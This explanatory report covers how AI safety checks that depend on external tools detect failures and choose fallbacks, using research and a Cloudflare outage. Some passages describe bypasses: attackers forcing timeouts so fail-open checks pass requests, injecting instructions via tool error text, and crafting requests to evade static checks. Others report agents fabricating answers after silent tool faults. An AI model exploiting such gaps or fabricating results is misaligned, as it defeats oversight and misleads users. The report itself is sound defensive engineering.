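# Fallback and incident response when a safety system's external tools fail

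## What a tool-dependent safety check is and what happens when it loses a tool

A safety check is the component of an AI system that decides whether a request, an output or an action may proceed. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper about AI agents that send email and move money, describes these checks as monitors that inspect a proposed action and block, rewrite or escalate it before it executes. Checks are built in different ways. *guardscope* (2026) lists toolkits that run a programmed sequence of checks around a model call (NeMo Guardrails), classifier models that screen text (Llama Guard), and agents that reason over another agent's actions (GuardAgent, ShieldAgent). In some coding agents, a model already reviews actions that a person used to approve, as Anthropic describes for Claude Code and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes for Codex.

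Many safety checks use only the text they are checking. Others first search a database, retrieve a policy clause, query a list of malicious web addresses or call a second model. Anything outside the check that it calls to reach a verdict is an external tool. A tool can make the verdict better informed, but it can also fail. When it fails, the system will still do something with the waiting request, even if nobody decided in advance what that should be.

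Web security, cloud computing, industrial safety engineering and hospitals have had to plan for safety checks that lose a tool they depend on. AI developers have published much less about this, so a good part of the usable evidence comes from those fields, and applying it to AI is an inference.

### One request, with tools

In an agentic evaluation, a model chooses and calls tools before giving its verdict. For example, a user might ask an assistant that can browse and send mail to open an invoice page at a given web address and forward it to everyone in accounts. The wording is ordinary, but the address went onto a threat list (a register of known malicious sites) at 6:40 that morning.

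The service holds the request and passes its text to the safety check. There, a program gives the safety model, which will decide the verdict, the request, the written policy, and a short description of each tool and its arguments. The model first outputs a tool call with the name of the threat-list tool and the address to look up. Because the model has no network connection, the program sends the query, waits up to a set time limit, adds the reply ("listed, phishing, 06:40") to the model's input, and runs the model again. The model may then call another tool, such as a search for the policy clause on stolen passwords, or output a verdict.

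The program then reads the verdict and enforces it. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, an allowed action runs. If an action is blocked, the agent receives a short explanation and proposes a different action from the same state. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) is stricter, because a block ends the agent's whole run.

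In *Tool-MCoT*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a check of this kind for posts that combine text and images. They trained a small model to use three tools, which read text inside an image, write a caption and detect objects. On a single graphics processor, the original model took 0.13 seconds without tools. A version that always used all three tools took 1.67 seconds, and a version trained to call tools only for harder items took 0.86 seconds. Both trained versions were far more accurate than the original, but they had also learned the moderation task itself, so the accuracy gap does not show how much the tools contributed.

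The selective version called the captioner on 48.4% of items, and its training examples used the captioner on every hard item. If the model kept to that pattern, roughly half the items used no tool, and a tool outage would not have affected them. It is therefore worth measuring how much of a check depends on its tools before designing a fallback.

### The same request, without tools

A static evaluation uses fixed rules, a classifier or one model call to assess only the input, without tools. For the invoice request, it processes the text once and returns a verdict.

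The input can still be detailed. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* makes one model call that includes the user's original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the complete arguments of the proposed action, the declared format of the tool the agent wants to use, and notes on its effects. It returns Allow or Block. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) relies mostly on rules instead. It compares each action with 42 text patterns and 170 rules, and an optional model judge reviews only the ambiguous cases. Without the judge, the median check takes a few milliseconds.

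Neither design would catch the invoice address unless the address itself looked odd. A static evaluation can detect a misspelt bank name or an instruction to hurry, but its information about the outside world dates from its last rule update or training run, so it doesn't include this morning's entry.

*HASTE* (2026) gives two cases that cannot be settled by reading the request alone, however carefully. In one, an agent is about to set a peak load to 8,000, but refuses after a lookup returns a legal range of 1,000 to 7,000. In the other, someone wants alerts switched off, and a lookup shows that they have no authority to request this. OpenAI reports that its automated code reviewer had better recall (the share of real problems it finds) and precision (the share of its complaints that are correct) when it could access the whole repository and run code. Applying this result to safety checks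 is an inference, though the *HASTE* cases make it plausible.

Static and agentic evaluations receive the same request, so the static one starts with no extra facts. Its advantage is that all its evidence is present at the start. An agentic evaluation relies partly on replies from external tools, and a reply alone is not enough to confirm that its information is current or complete.

### How a tool can fail

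Researchers who study tool failures mostly use fault injection, which means breaking a component deliberately to observe how the rest behaves. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected nine types of fault into agents' tools. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, used four, and Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, sorted failures into classes by the signals they produce. Their lists overlap heavily. Applied to a safety check, they come to roughly this:

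| Fault | What the safety check receives | Example | Loud or silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable | A connection error or "not found" | The operator has retired the endpoint | Loud |
| Slow | Nothing before the time limit | A database is overloaded | Loud once the limit expires |
| Rate-limited | A refusal to serve more calls for now | Traffic exceeds the agreed quota | Loud |
| Refused credentials | An "unauthorised" error | An access key expired overnight | Loud |
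| Changed format | A rejected query or an unreadable reply | A new release renames a field | Usually loud |
| Stale | Well-formed data from an earlier time | A cache serves yesterday's threat list | Silent |
| Empty or cut short | A valid reply with few entries or none | Someone is rebuilding the search index | Silent |
| Wrong | A plausible value that is false | The reply describes a different address | Silent |

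The last column follows Kraishan's distinction between loud faults, which come with an error, and silent faults, which return plausible data that is wrong, old or empty. Kraishan's silent faults kept the type and shape of the true reply but altered its content by shifting a number by 20 to 60 percent, removing an element from a list, or changing a field. A threat list with one element missing, for example, would still be readable.

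Suresh Babu and Agrawal use "silent failure" a little differently, to mean a bad result that the system returns without detecting it. It seems cleaner to use "silent" to describe the fault itself, so that the name doesn't change when someone adds a check that catches it. Yesterday's threat list is then a silent fault even where a date check catches it.

Some entries depend on how the system is set up. A slow tool produces an error only if someone has set a time limit; otherwise, the request hangs. A renamed field causes an error if the program rejects the reply, but no error appears if the program fills the gap with a default value.

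Safety checks need to handle empty replies with particular care. An empty reply is at least slightly suspicious in most lookups, but it is the normal result when a threat list is checked for a clean address. Kaynar and colleagues compared three replies injected at the same point in 27 data-handling tasks, with four models. The agent ended up asserting a wrong or unsupported answer in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty reply, and 16.0% when it explicitly refused. An empty reply could well do more harm in a safety check than this ranking suggests, because "no match" is treated as permission, but this is an inference that the experiment did not test.

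Wrong replies are hardest to spot when they are short. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026), each security tool takes a request and a proposed action and returns only true or false. The prompt for the final decision tells the reviewing model to be cautious about rejecting requests, since they have already passed the security tools. A tool that wrongly passes a request therefore removes a warning and also makes the final reviewer more lenient.

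Faults also differ in how long they last. Kaynar and colleagues treated timeouts, network errors and locked databases as transient, so a second attempt succeeded half the time. Refused credentials, missing resources and corrupted or partial replies persisted through every retry. Real faults don't divide as neatly, but the distinction matters when a request is waiting on the check, because retrying may resolve a timeout but only adds delay if a key has expired.

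### A failed tool, a failed safety model and a refusal

A user whose request does not go through usually cannot tell which of three things happened.

The safety model may still run after the tool has failed. It can then judge the request on the remaining information, which makes a switch to static evaluation possible. If the fault is silent, the model may give a confident verdict based on bad evidence, with no visible interruption.

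The safety model itself may also fail by timing out, crashing or returning output the program cannot read. The check then produces no verdict, neither approval nor refusal. A static evaluation that relies on the same model is also unavailable, so only fixed rules, a separate classifier or a different model can take over.

Or the check may have worked and refused the request. A deliberate refusal should not trigger a fallback, because that would give a harmful request a second chance to pass, this time through a weaker check. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, retries after server errors and timeouts but does not re-send a request that an organisation's policy check has denied, because the denial is about the request's content.

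Mistaking a fault for a refusal also does harm. Harmless users are told that they have broken a rule, and the operator sees a jump in blocks and starts looking for an attack. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* blocks on invalid responses, errors and timeouts, so operators could distinguish its crashes from its refusals only if a log recorded the reason for each block. Yang's AgentTrust makes the difference easier to see. When its model judge is unreachable, it returns "review" with a confidence score of 0.3, lower than for any other outcome in the system. A "review" result sends the action to a person or a second policy.

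### An invented service

Suppose a service receives 100 requests a second, and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. All numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A check's miss rate is the share of harmful requests it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks.

| | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full check (agentic, queries a threat list) | 5% | 0.5% |
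| Static check (no tools) | 20% | 3% |

In normal operation, the full check handles every request. It receives 6,000 requests a minute, of which 6 are harmful, and misses an average of 0.3 harmful requests a minute, or 18 an hour. It also blocks about 30 of the 5,994 harmless requests each minute. Because harmful requests are so rare, about five in six blocked requests are harmless. The fair baseline for any fallback is this record, not a perfect check.

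### What the operator has to settle beforehand

The operator of this service has three questions to answer before the threat list goes down.

A check that cannot produce a verdict can fail open, which lets the item through, or fail closed, which blocks it. It can also enter a degraded mode, a planned way of running with reduced function after a part has failed. For the invented service, that means running only the static check. Switching to the fallback is called failover, and returning to normal operation is called failback. The right choice depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false block, so it may differ between reading a web page and sending money.

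The fallback must take over quickly because requests keep arriving at 100 a second during the switch. A circuit breaker, code that stops calling a failing dependency for a while and sends traffic straight to the fallback, can shorten the switch. The fallback must also be reliable. The measure of reliability is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a standby function does not work when the system calls on it. A common-cause failure, one event that disables both the main path and its fallback, can raise this probability even if the fallback is otherwise reliable. For example, if the static check loads its rules from the same database that holds the threat list, a database outage makes both unavailable.

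Testing a fallback is the way to know beforehand whether it works. Fallback code is idle most of the time, so it collects dormant faults, which are defects that go unnoticed until someone uses or tests the code. An expired key in the static check, for example, would cause no trouble for months and then make the check fail in the first minute of an outage. The direct way to find such a defect is fault injection, which here means deliberately cutting off the threat list while the people who can restore it are watching.

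## How a failed tool is recognised

A fallback can take over only after something has detected that the tool failed. Until then, the safety check keeps issuing verdicts with part of its evidence missing. Either the program around the safety model tests the tool's replies, or the model itself recognises that a reply is wrong. Experiments with general-purpose agents suggest that models catch most of the obvious faults but miss many of the silent ones, so the program has to do much of the detection.

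### Tests on a single reply

The easiest test is to check the error code. Web services send a status number with each reply, such as 401 for refused credentials, 429 for too many calls and 503 for a service that is temporarily down. If the tool doesn't reply within a set time, the calling system raises a timeout error instead.

Error codes and fields are better at showing that a call failed than why. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent flawed queries to commercial services from 27 vendors. One vendor returned code 400, which normally means that the query is faulty, when it received too many calls, and the only way to tell the two problems apart was to repeat the call. In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) found that error fields revealed 18 of 21 induced failures but never a specific cause.

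A format check compares the tool's reply with a written description of its fields, confirming for example that required fields are present, that a date is a date, and that a score lies between 0 and 1. It catches renamed fields and error pages that arrive with a success code. The same kind of description can catch a bad query before it is sent. Li and colleagues scored 111 flawed queries for which the vendor had listed the permitted values in machine-readable form, and all of them produced an explicit error. Of the 61 for which the rule was written only in prose, 44 failed silently.

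A freshness stamp is a date in the reply that shows when the list was last updated successfully, and the program rejects any reply with a stamp older than a set limit. If the server instead stamps each reply with the current time, yesterday's list looks new. The date of the newest entry doesn't work well either, because a night without new entries then looks like a fault.

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) measured how many faults such tests catch. Their program learned rules from runs in which every tool worked, for example that a price is always positive or that one date never precedes another. It flagged 79.6% of the silent faults in the ToolMaze benchmark and wrongly flagged 1.39% of the healthy replies. Detection fell to about 46% on a second set of faults, written from a catalogue of real incidents by someone who had not seen the rules. In that set, it caught 25 of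 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 in plausible text.

Rules that check details such as prices or pairs of dates have almost nothing to check in a "no match" from a threat list, and a false "no match" can be identical to a true one.

### "No match found" and "the search did not run"

Li and colleagues give an example from a commercial people-search service. A query for staff with the seniority "vp" at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 people, and the same query with "vice_president" returned none. Both replies carried a success code and no error. In a third query they wrote the company size with a hyphen instead of a comma, and the service dropped the condition without notice, returning 160,884 people, exactly as many as when they gave no size.

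A threat list could fail in a similar way. If the list stores bare site names and the safety check sends full web addresses, every lookup might return "no match", even for malicious sites.

A tool therefore needs separate return values for a search that found nothing and a search that did not run. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which proposes written contracts for company agents, has the program attach one of four statuses to every piece of required evidence. Applied to the threat list, they would work like this:

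| Status | What happened | What the safety check may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The search ran and found an entry | The address is on the list |
| Empty match | The search ran and found no entry | The address is not on the list, if the list covers such addresses |
| Lookup error | The search did not run or did not finish | Nothing |
| Stale | The search ran on an old copy | Nothing about recent entries |

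Under these contracts, a program may never turn an empty match or a lookup error into a default such as zero or false. The security tools described earlier return only true or false, so when a lookup crashes, they have to report one of those two verdicts. Programmers can easily make this mistake in Python, for example, because an empty list and a missing value both count as false in a simple test.

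Separate values help only if the tool can tell the cases apart. The people-search service could not, and would have labelled "vice_president" an empty match. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) makes the same point about search tools. It cites an experiment in which an explicit error flag stopped agents from fabricating answers, but a search tool cannot raise such a flag because it cannot detect its own failure. The operator has to test the tool from outside in these cases.

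### Tests across many replies

To detect a failed tool, the program can record how many entries the threat list holds and what share of lookups find a match, then compare these figures with a baseline. A drop from two million entries to forty thousand overnight should raise an alarm even if every reply is well formed. Li and colleagues recommend a similar test for single queries, in which the program repeats the query without its conditions. If this returns plenty of rows and the original query returned none, the data is there and the conditions may be at fault.

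Another way to recognise a failed tool is a known-answer query, a lookup that must return a match. The operator places an invented address on the threat list and has the program look it up every minute. If the reply is "no match", the tool has failed, whatever its status code. None of the studies reviewed here tried this on a safety check. Li and colleagues used the closest method. They compared every flawed query with a valid one and left out any service whose basic query returned nothing, because it gave them no result for comparison.

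A test query for an address that must match should use the same route, credentials and address format as real lookups. It should also bypass any cache, because a cache could keep returning the right reply after the database has failed. A second query, for an address that must not match, detects a tool that has started to match everything. Adding a new test address every hour and looking it up shows whether updates still arrive.

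Known-answer queries are weak at detecting partial data loss. If a fault removes a fraction *f* of the entries at random, all *k* test entries survive with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. With a tenth of the list gone, a check using one test entry misses the fault 90% of the time, and a check using twenty still misses it 12% of the time. Counting the entries reveals such a loss directly. Real losses often follow the database's own divisions, so it makes sense to put a test entry in each one.

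### Six hours of empty replies

Suppose that a rebuild in the invented service leaves the threat-list index empty at midnight. Every lookup returns "no match" with a success code until an engineer discovers the fault at six in the morning. By then the service has received 2,160,000 requests, of which 2,160 are harmful. With a working index, the full check would have missed 5% of the harmful requests, or 108. If it performs like the static check while the index is empty, it misses 20%, or 432, so 324 more harmful requests pass.

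That calculation's assumption could be too optimistic. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, removed the documents that supported the correct answers and let agents search the rest. Every model did worse than when it answered without searching. The parallel is loose, because those agents received irrelevant documents rather than an empty reply. Still, a check that receives "no match" might be more likely to pass a malicious address than a static check that does no lookup.

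The operator would not notice the fault from the number of blocked requests. The service normally blocks about 2,140 requests an hour. If the check trusts the empty replies and its false-block rate stays at 0.5%, the hourly total falls by 54, but it already varies by about 46 in either direction by chance.

The number of matches is a much better sign of this fault. The list accounts for 15 points of the catch rate, or 0.9 harmful requests a minute, so it should produce at least nine matches in ten minutes on average. If harmful requests arrive independently, the chance that a healthy list produces no matches in a ten-minute block is e⁻⁹, or about 1 in 8,000. An alarm that goes off after any empty block would therefore give a false alarm about once in eight weeks. It would catch this fault within twenty minutes, after at most 18 or so extra misses. Five-minute blocks would catch it sooner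 but would cause three false alarms a day. Real attacks come in bursts, so a healthy list will have empty blocks more often than this calculation predicts.

A known-answer query every minute does not depend on the traffic. It would find the empty index after about one extra miss.

### Leaving the model to notice

Kraishan tested whether agents notice faults by themselves. The experiment used 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, and six models: one reasoning and one non-reasoning model from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each of the 1,920 trials contained at most one fault, and 1,694 remained after Kraishan removed those in which the planned fault never occurred. A separate model with no information about the fault read what the agent wrote after the tool's reply and judged whether the agent had treated the reply as a problem.

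Agents flagged the tool's reply as faulty in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded. The last figure may matter most for a safety check. Suppose 1 lookup in 100 returns a wrong value and the safety model flags replies at the same rates. In 10,000 lookups it would flag about 59 wrong replies and some 2,650 correct ones, so an operator could not rely on its flags to trigger a fallback.

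Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, though they changed their next action more often. Detection of silent faults also stayed at about 60% when models were told to check every result, although Kraishan tested this instruction on only one model family.

Kaynar and colleagues examined what agents told the user at the end of a task. Four models worked on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, in 2,100 runs with a planned fault. Correct recovery ranged from 18.9% of runs for Llama-3.1-8B to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V4. Depending on the model, between 5.5% and 25.9% of runs ended in a confident fabrication. The kind of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool denied permission, agents honestly reported having no result in 78.1% of runs, whereas truncated data led to fabrication in 38.3%. Agents rarely questioned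 damaged data. In 554 of 609 runs with partial or malformed replies, they repeated the affected call at most once.

When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's result, but Kraishan compared models with different training, while Kaynar and colleagues tested the same models with and without written reasoning. Some reasoning appears to help, but it is unclear whether more helps further.

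One monitor uses a stronger model to review the agent's steps once an error has appeared. Code then checks whether the figures in the final answer occur in any tool reply or follow from the retrieved rows. The monitor raised correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. With truncated data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of those 324 runs the monitor never acted because no error had appeared, and an answer computed from half the rows is still consistent with the rows retrieved. A second model monitoring a safety check would probably have the same gap when the threat list is empty but no error appears.

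Suresh Babu and Agrawal report much better results from a program that matches each failure signal to a remedy, such as a retry for a timeout or a new retrieval for stale data, and then has a verifier check the outcome. The verifier made no difference to the success rate when faults were obvious. When tools returned plausible but wrong values, systems without a verifier returned undetected errors in 13.2% to 17.6% of runs, while the full system returned none. But these tests used simulated tools and faults built from fixed templates. In a small trial with a live model, the verifier raised the detection rate from 20% to 46.7%.

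The agent experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to the case of an empty threat list, because real services returned nothing for queries they had failed to interpret. In 94 such runs, agents tried another search term 11 times and never recovered. In 41% of the runs, they told the user that no such records existed. Li and colleagues are affiliated with Monid, the company whose service provided the connection to the vendors. They disclose this affiliation and have published the record of every call.

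A model may keep querying a failed tool even after noticing that its results are useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 used a search tool that had stopped working. On 284 questions, it judged five results in a row useless, but it then answered only one of those questions voluntarily. When the experimenters forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

All these agents were doing tasks for a user, not deciding whether a request was safe. The general pattern should hold for a safety model, which also receives tool replies as text and has little else to judge them by, but the percentages may differ. A safety model makes fewer calls and has no long plan to track, which could make it more attentive. But most of its lookups correctly return nothing, and even an attentive model cannot tell a true "no match" from a false one with the same wording.

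### Passing the error on to the model

After the program recognises a fault, it may still have the safety model judge the request without the tool, in which case it must tell the model about the fault. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters to see how the delivery of an error changes what a model does next. When they left a temporary error inside the tool's reply, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, although repeating it was correct. When they moved the error into a separate note in the user's turn, the same five models nearly always acted correctly.

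The sixth model, Llama-3.1-8B, behaved differently depending on where the note appeared. When the note replaced the failed call in the conversation, the model kept calling the tool after errors that no retry could fix. Even with the added words "Do not call any tool again", it stopped in 0 of 60 cases. When the note came in a new user turn after the failed call, it stopped in 59 of 60. In a safety check, a model that kept calling a failed tool would delay the request until some limit stopped it.

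Woo and colleagues then built the better form of delivery into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze tasks with explicit errors, success rose by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 points for large ones. On Kraishan's tasks, it did not measurably change. The gains were limited partly because the software had to guess the kind of error from its wording, and it attached the right advice to only 29.8% of the explicit errors in ToolMaze. A program that received the exact kind of fault scored a further 16.8 points higher with small models and 18.5 points higher with large ones. The program around a safety check makes the tool calls itself, so it often has this information and should pass it on.

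The content of the message matters too. In Panthi and Abdelfattah's experiments, only warning the agent that a reply looked wrong did no better than giving no warning, but adding a list of other tools it could use raised completion by 11.4 points. A safety model might similarly be told "The threat list is unavailable; treat the address as unchecked", though nobody has tested this.

Copying the tool's error text into the user's turn carries a risk that Woo and colleagues point out but did not test. Models tend to give the user's turn more authority than a tool reply, so an attacker who controls the error text could insert instructions that the model is more likely to follow. For a safety check, it seems wiser to use a fixed sentence for each kind of fault instead of the tool's wording.

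## Blocking, allowing or switching to a static check

After the program detects that the threat list is down, it still has to handle incoming requests. It can let them through, block them, run the static check on them, hold them until the list is back, refer them to a person, or switch off only the functions where a mistake would be serious. An operator can also combine these options, for example by holding outgoing mail and running the static check on everything else.

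### What each option involves

Failing open keeps the service running for everyone, including the people the check is meant to stop. It suits actions that are easy to undo and advisory checks, where a later check or a person will look at the same item anyway. Failing closed suits payments, deletions and other irreversible actions, but it mostly blocks harmless users. In the invented service, 999 of every 1,000 requests it blocks are harmless.

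The static check gives every request a verdict, though a less reliable one than the full check would give. The operator has to build it and measure its errors before the outage, which takes much more work than writing a rule that blocks or allows everything.

Holding means the system keeps the item and runs the full check when the tool is working again. Email, posts awaiting publication and overnight jobs can usually wait, but a live conversation can't. After a ten-minute outage, the invented service would be holding 60,000 requests. If the full check can handle 120 requests a second while 100 new ones arrive, clearing the backlog would take another 50 minutes. Some systems deliver the item at once and check it again later, which helps only if the operator can still reverse the effect, for example by removing a message from an inbox.

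Asking a person works when there are few requests. Reviewing those 60,000 requests at one minute each would take 1,000 hours. Asking is more practical when an agent works beside its user, as coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex often do. But the person can't use the failed tool either, so the invoice link would look just as ordinary to them.

The last option is to disable only the risky functions. cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* documents a plugin that sends an agent's messages and tool calls to an outside security scanner. When a scan fails under the default settings, one part of the plugin blocks the tools it classes as sensitive and those that write or edit, and another part warns the model to be extremely careful. The invented assistant could similarly keep summarising pages but refuse to send mail.

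### Choosing by cost

A short calculation shows when each of the three immediate options is cheapest. Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *m* the static check's miss rate and *f* its false-block rate. Let *C* be the cost of passing one harmful request, measured in harmless requests blocked. If *C* is 500, the operator would accept 500 wrongly blocked requests to stop one harmful one. The average cost per request is then:

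- *pC* for failing open, because every harmful request passes
- *pmC* + (1 − *p*)*f* for the static check, which passes some harmful requests and blocks some harmless ones
- 1 − *p* for failing closed, because every harmless request is blocked

The static check is cheaper than failing open when *pmC* + (1 − *p*)*f* < *pC*, which rearranges to

*C* > *f*(1 − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *m*)).

Failing closed is cheaper than the static check when 1 − *p* < *pmC* + (1 − *p*)*f*, or

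*C* > (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*) / (*pm*).

In the invented service, *p* is 0.001, *m* is 0.2 and *f* is 0.03, so the thresholds for *C* are about 37 and 4,845. The service should fail open when *C* is below 37, use the static check when *C* is between the thresholds, and fail closed when *C* is above 4,845. The table applies this rule to a ten-minute outage with 60,000 requests, using three possible values of *C*. The last row shows what the full check would have done with the same traffic.

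| Response | Harmful passed | Harmless blocked | Cost if *C* = 10 | Cost if *C* = 500 | Cost if *C* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 60 | 0 | 600 | 30,000 | 600,000 |
| Static check | 12 | 1,798 | 1,918 | 7,798 | 121,798 |
| Fail closed | 0 | 59,940 | 59,940 | 59,940 | 59,940 |
| Full check | 3 | 300 | 330 | 1,800 | 30,300 |

Nobody knows *C* precisely, but a rough estimate will often do because the static check is the best option over a wide range of values. The range stays wide even if the check is much worse than expected, running from 60 to 1,938 with a miss rate of 50%. A static check is the best option for some values of *C* whenever *m* + *f* is less than 1, that is, whenever it blocks a larger share of harmful requests than of harmless ones. Without a static check, the operator has to choose between failing open and failing closed, and the threshold between them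 is (1 − *p*)/*p*, or 999.

The calculation also applies to holding requests. If *C* is 500 and the full check eventually judges every held request, holding does less harm than the static check when delaying a harmless user is less than about a tenth as bad as blocking one. That is probably the case for a newsletter but not for a question in a chat.

Both *C* and *p* differ between functions. An operator might set *C* at 10 for summarising a page and 10,000 for paying an invoice, and would then fail open for the summary and closed for the payment. Withdrawing only the risky functions amounts to making this calculation separately for each function.

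### When an attacker causes the outage

The calculation assumes that the share of harmful requests stays the same during an outage. That is reasonable if a database fails by accident for ten minutes, because few attackers will notice in time. But an attacker who caused the failure is ready for it and can send the kinds of requests that the static check tends to miss, which raises both *p* and *m*.

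| Situation | *p* | *m* | Static beats open above | Closed beats static above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental outage | 0.1% | 20% | 37 | 4,845 |
| Ten times the share of harmful requests | 1% | 20% | 3.7 | 480 |
| The same, with requests chosen to pass the static check | 1% | 80% | 15 | 120 |

An operator who puts *C* at 500 would use the static check in an accidental outage but should block everything in the other two cases.

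An attacker may only need to make the tool fail on their own requests. Acteon's *LLM Guardrails*, the documentation for a gateway that uses a language model to review actions, warns that anyone who can force the reviewing model to time out can bypass a check that fails open. In this case, *p* is the harmful share of requests that received no verdict, which can be far higher than the share across all traffic.

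Suppose that 1 in 10,000 harmless requests to the invented service times out by accident, or 36 an hour. If attackers can force a timeout for a tenth of the 360 harmful requests, that adds another 36. Half of the requests without a verdict are then harmful, and failing closed is better than the static check once *C* exceeds about 5. It could therefore make sense to block a request when its timeout is isolated, since a harmless user can try again, and to use the static check only when lookups are failing for everyone. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and no source reviewed here has tested it.

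Failing closed gives a different attacker an opening. Someone who wants the whole service offline needs only to take down the threat list.

### How browsers dealt with failed certificate checks

Web browsers faced the same choice for more than a decade. When a browser opens a secure page, the site sends a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. The certificate authority that issued it can revoke it early, for example after someone steals the key. A browser could check for revocation by querying the authority's server through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which in effect made the browser a safety check with one external tool.

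ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a blog post from inside the Chrome team, explains why the major browsers failed open. Hotel networks often require guests to log in on a secure page while blocking all other traffic, including OCSP lookups, so a strict browser would have rejected the login page. If a certificate authority had gone down, a strict browser would also have blocked every site that used its certificates. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) adds that if every browser failed closed, an attacker could take down many websites by overwhelming one OCSP server. The authorities might not have been able to pay for defences against such an attack.

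Both posts nevertheless argue that failing open made the check almost worthless. To exploit a stolen key, an attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic, and an attacker who can do that can usually block the OCSP lookup too. The 2012 post compares the check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, because it worked nearly all the time but failed when an attack was under way. The check also had drawbacks for every user, since a successful lookup took a median of about 300 milliseconds and revealed to the authority which site the person was visiting.

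The 2014 post makes an exception for signed programs and documents. An attacker can email one without controlling the victim's network, so even a check that fails open forces the attacker to find a way to block the lookup. The value of failing open therefore depends on whether the attacker can block the lookup.

Not everyone accepted the argument against online checks. GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* recommended a Firefox setting that rejected any certificate the browser could not check, and reported using it since its introduction without a problem. That is one organisation's experience, and it does not resolve the concern about overwhelmed servers, because an attacker gains little by taking down an OCSP server when few browsers fail closed. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* also aimed to fail closed as far as possible, but without slowing connections, storing large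 amounts of data or exposing more private information than necessary.

Browser makers eventually avoided the choice between blocking and allowing by storing revocation data in the browser. From 2012, Chrome's developers planned to send users a list of important revocations through the browser's update system, so that the browser could check a certificate without an online lookup. The list is harder to defeat than an OCSP lookup, because an attacker has to block every update from the moment of revocation instead of blocking the lookup only during the attack.

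Chrome's list covered only about 35,000 of four million revocations, or roughly 1%, according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025). Firefox's own system, CRLite, compresses all the revocations recorded in public certificate logs into downloads that average 300 kilobytes a day, and updates them every 12 hours. Mozilla turned it on for all desktop users from Firefox 137 and announced that Firefox 142 would stop making OCSP lookups for the most basic class of certificate. As CRLite's share of revocation checks rose from zero to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

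The industry was already giving up on online lookups. Feisty Duck, a security training company, reports that in August 2023 the body that sets rules for certificate authorities voted to make OCSP optional and published revocation lists mandatory. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit authority, shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) reports that the service had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year. ISRG, the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, told users that most OCSP software failed open and would keep working without the service. Let's Encrypt had also offered a stricter variant, which required a site to supply a recent OCSP reply along with its certificate. *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, also from Let's Encrypt, reports that a very small percentage of subscribers had asked for it. By April 2026, Ascertia,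 a vendor of certificate software, listed Chrome and Microsoft Edge as making no online revocation checks by default.

Local lists also have gaps. A user reported in Mozilla's public bug tracker that current versions of Firefox accepted revoked Let's Encrypt certificates after Let's Encrypt stopped offering OCSP for new certificates. A single report does not show how common the problem was, but it is a reason to test a local list's coverage before removing the lookup it replaces.

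Applying this to AI is an inference, though a fairly direct one for threat lists. If the static check stores its own copy of the list, an outage leaves it with an older list instead of none. Lightspeed Systems' school web filter already does this by storing the latest policy on each device. A copy from midnight would still miss the invoice address listed at 6:40, and the method doesn't work for lookups whose answer depends on the request, such as a second model's opinion of it.

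### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Browser makers argued over their failure mode for years, whereas Cloudflare discovered one of its own during an outage. Cloudflare's network carries and filters traffic between websites and their visitors. Its Bot Management product scores each request with a machine-learning model, and customers can use the score to block automated visitors. The model depends on a file listing the traits it should consider. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bot.

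In its post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query then returned duplicate rows, and the file grew beyond the 200 traits for which the software had reserved memory. The model normally used about 60. The effect depended on which version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles each request, a customer was using. The newer version crashed and returned an error page for any traffic that needed Bot Management. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors. Customers on the older version who did not use the score noticed nothing.

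One oversized file therefore caused a total block in the newer version and many false blocks in the older one. Nobody had chosen either outcome as the policy for a missing score. In the newer version, a programmer had assumed that the file would always load. The older version turned a missing result into a number that looked like a verdict. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* forbids this kind of default.

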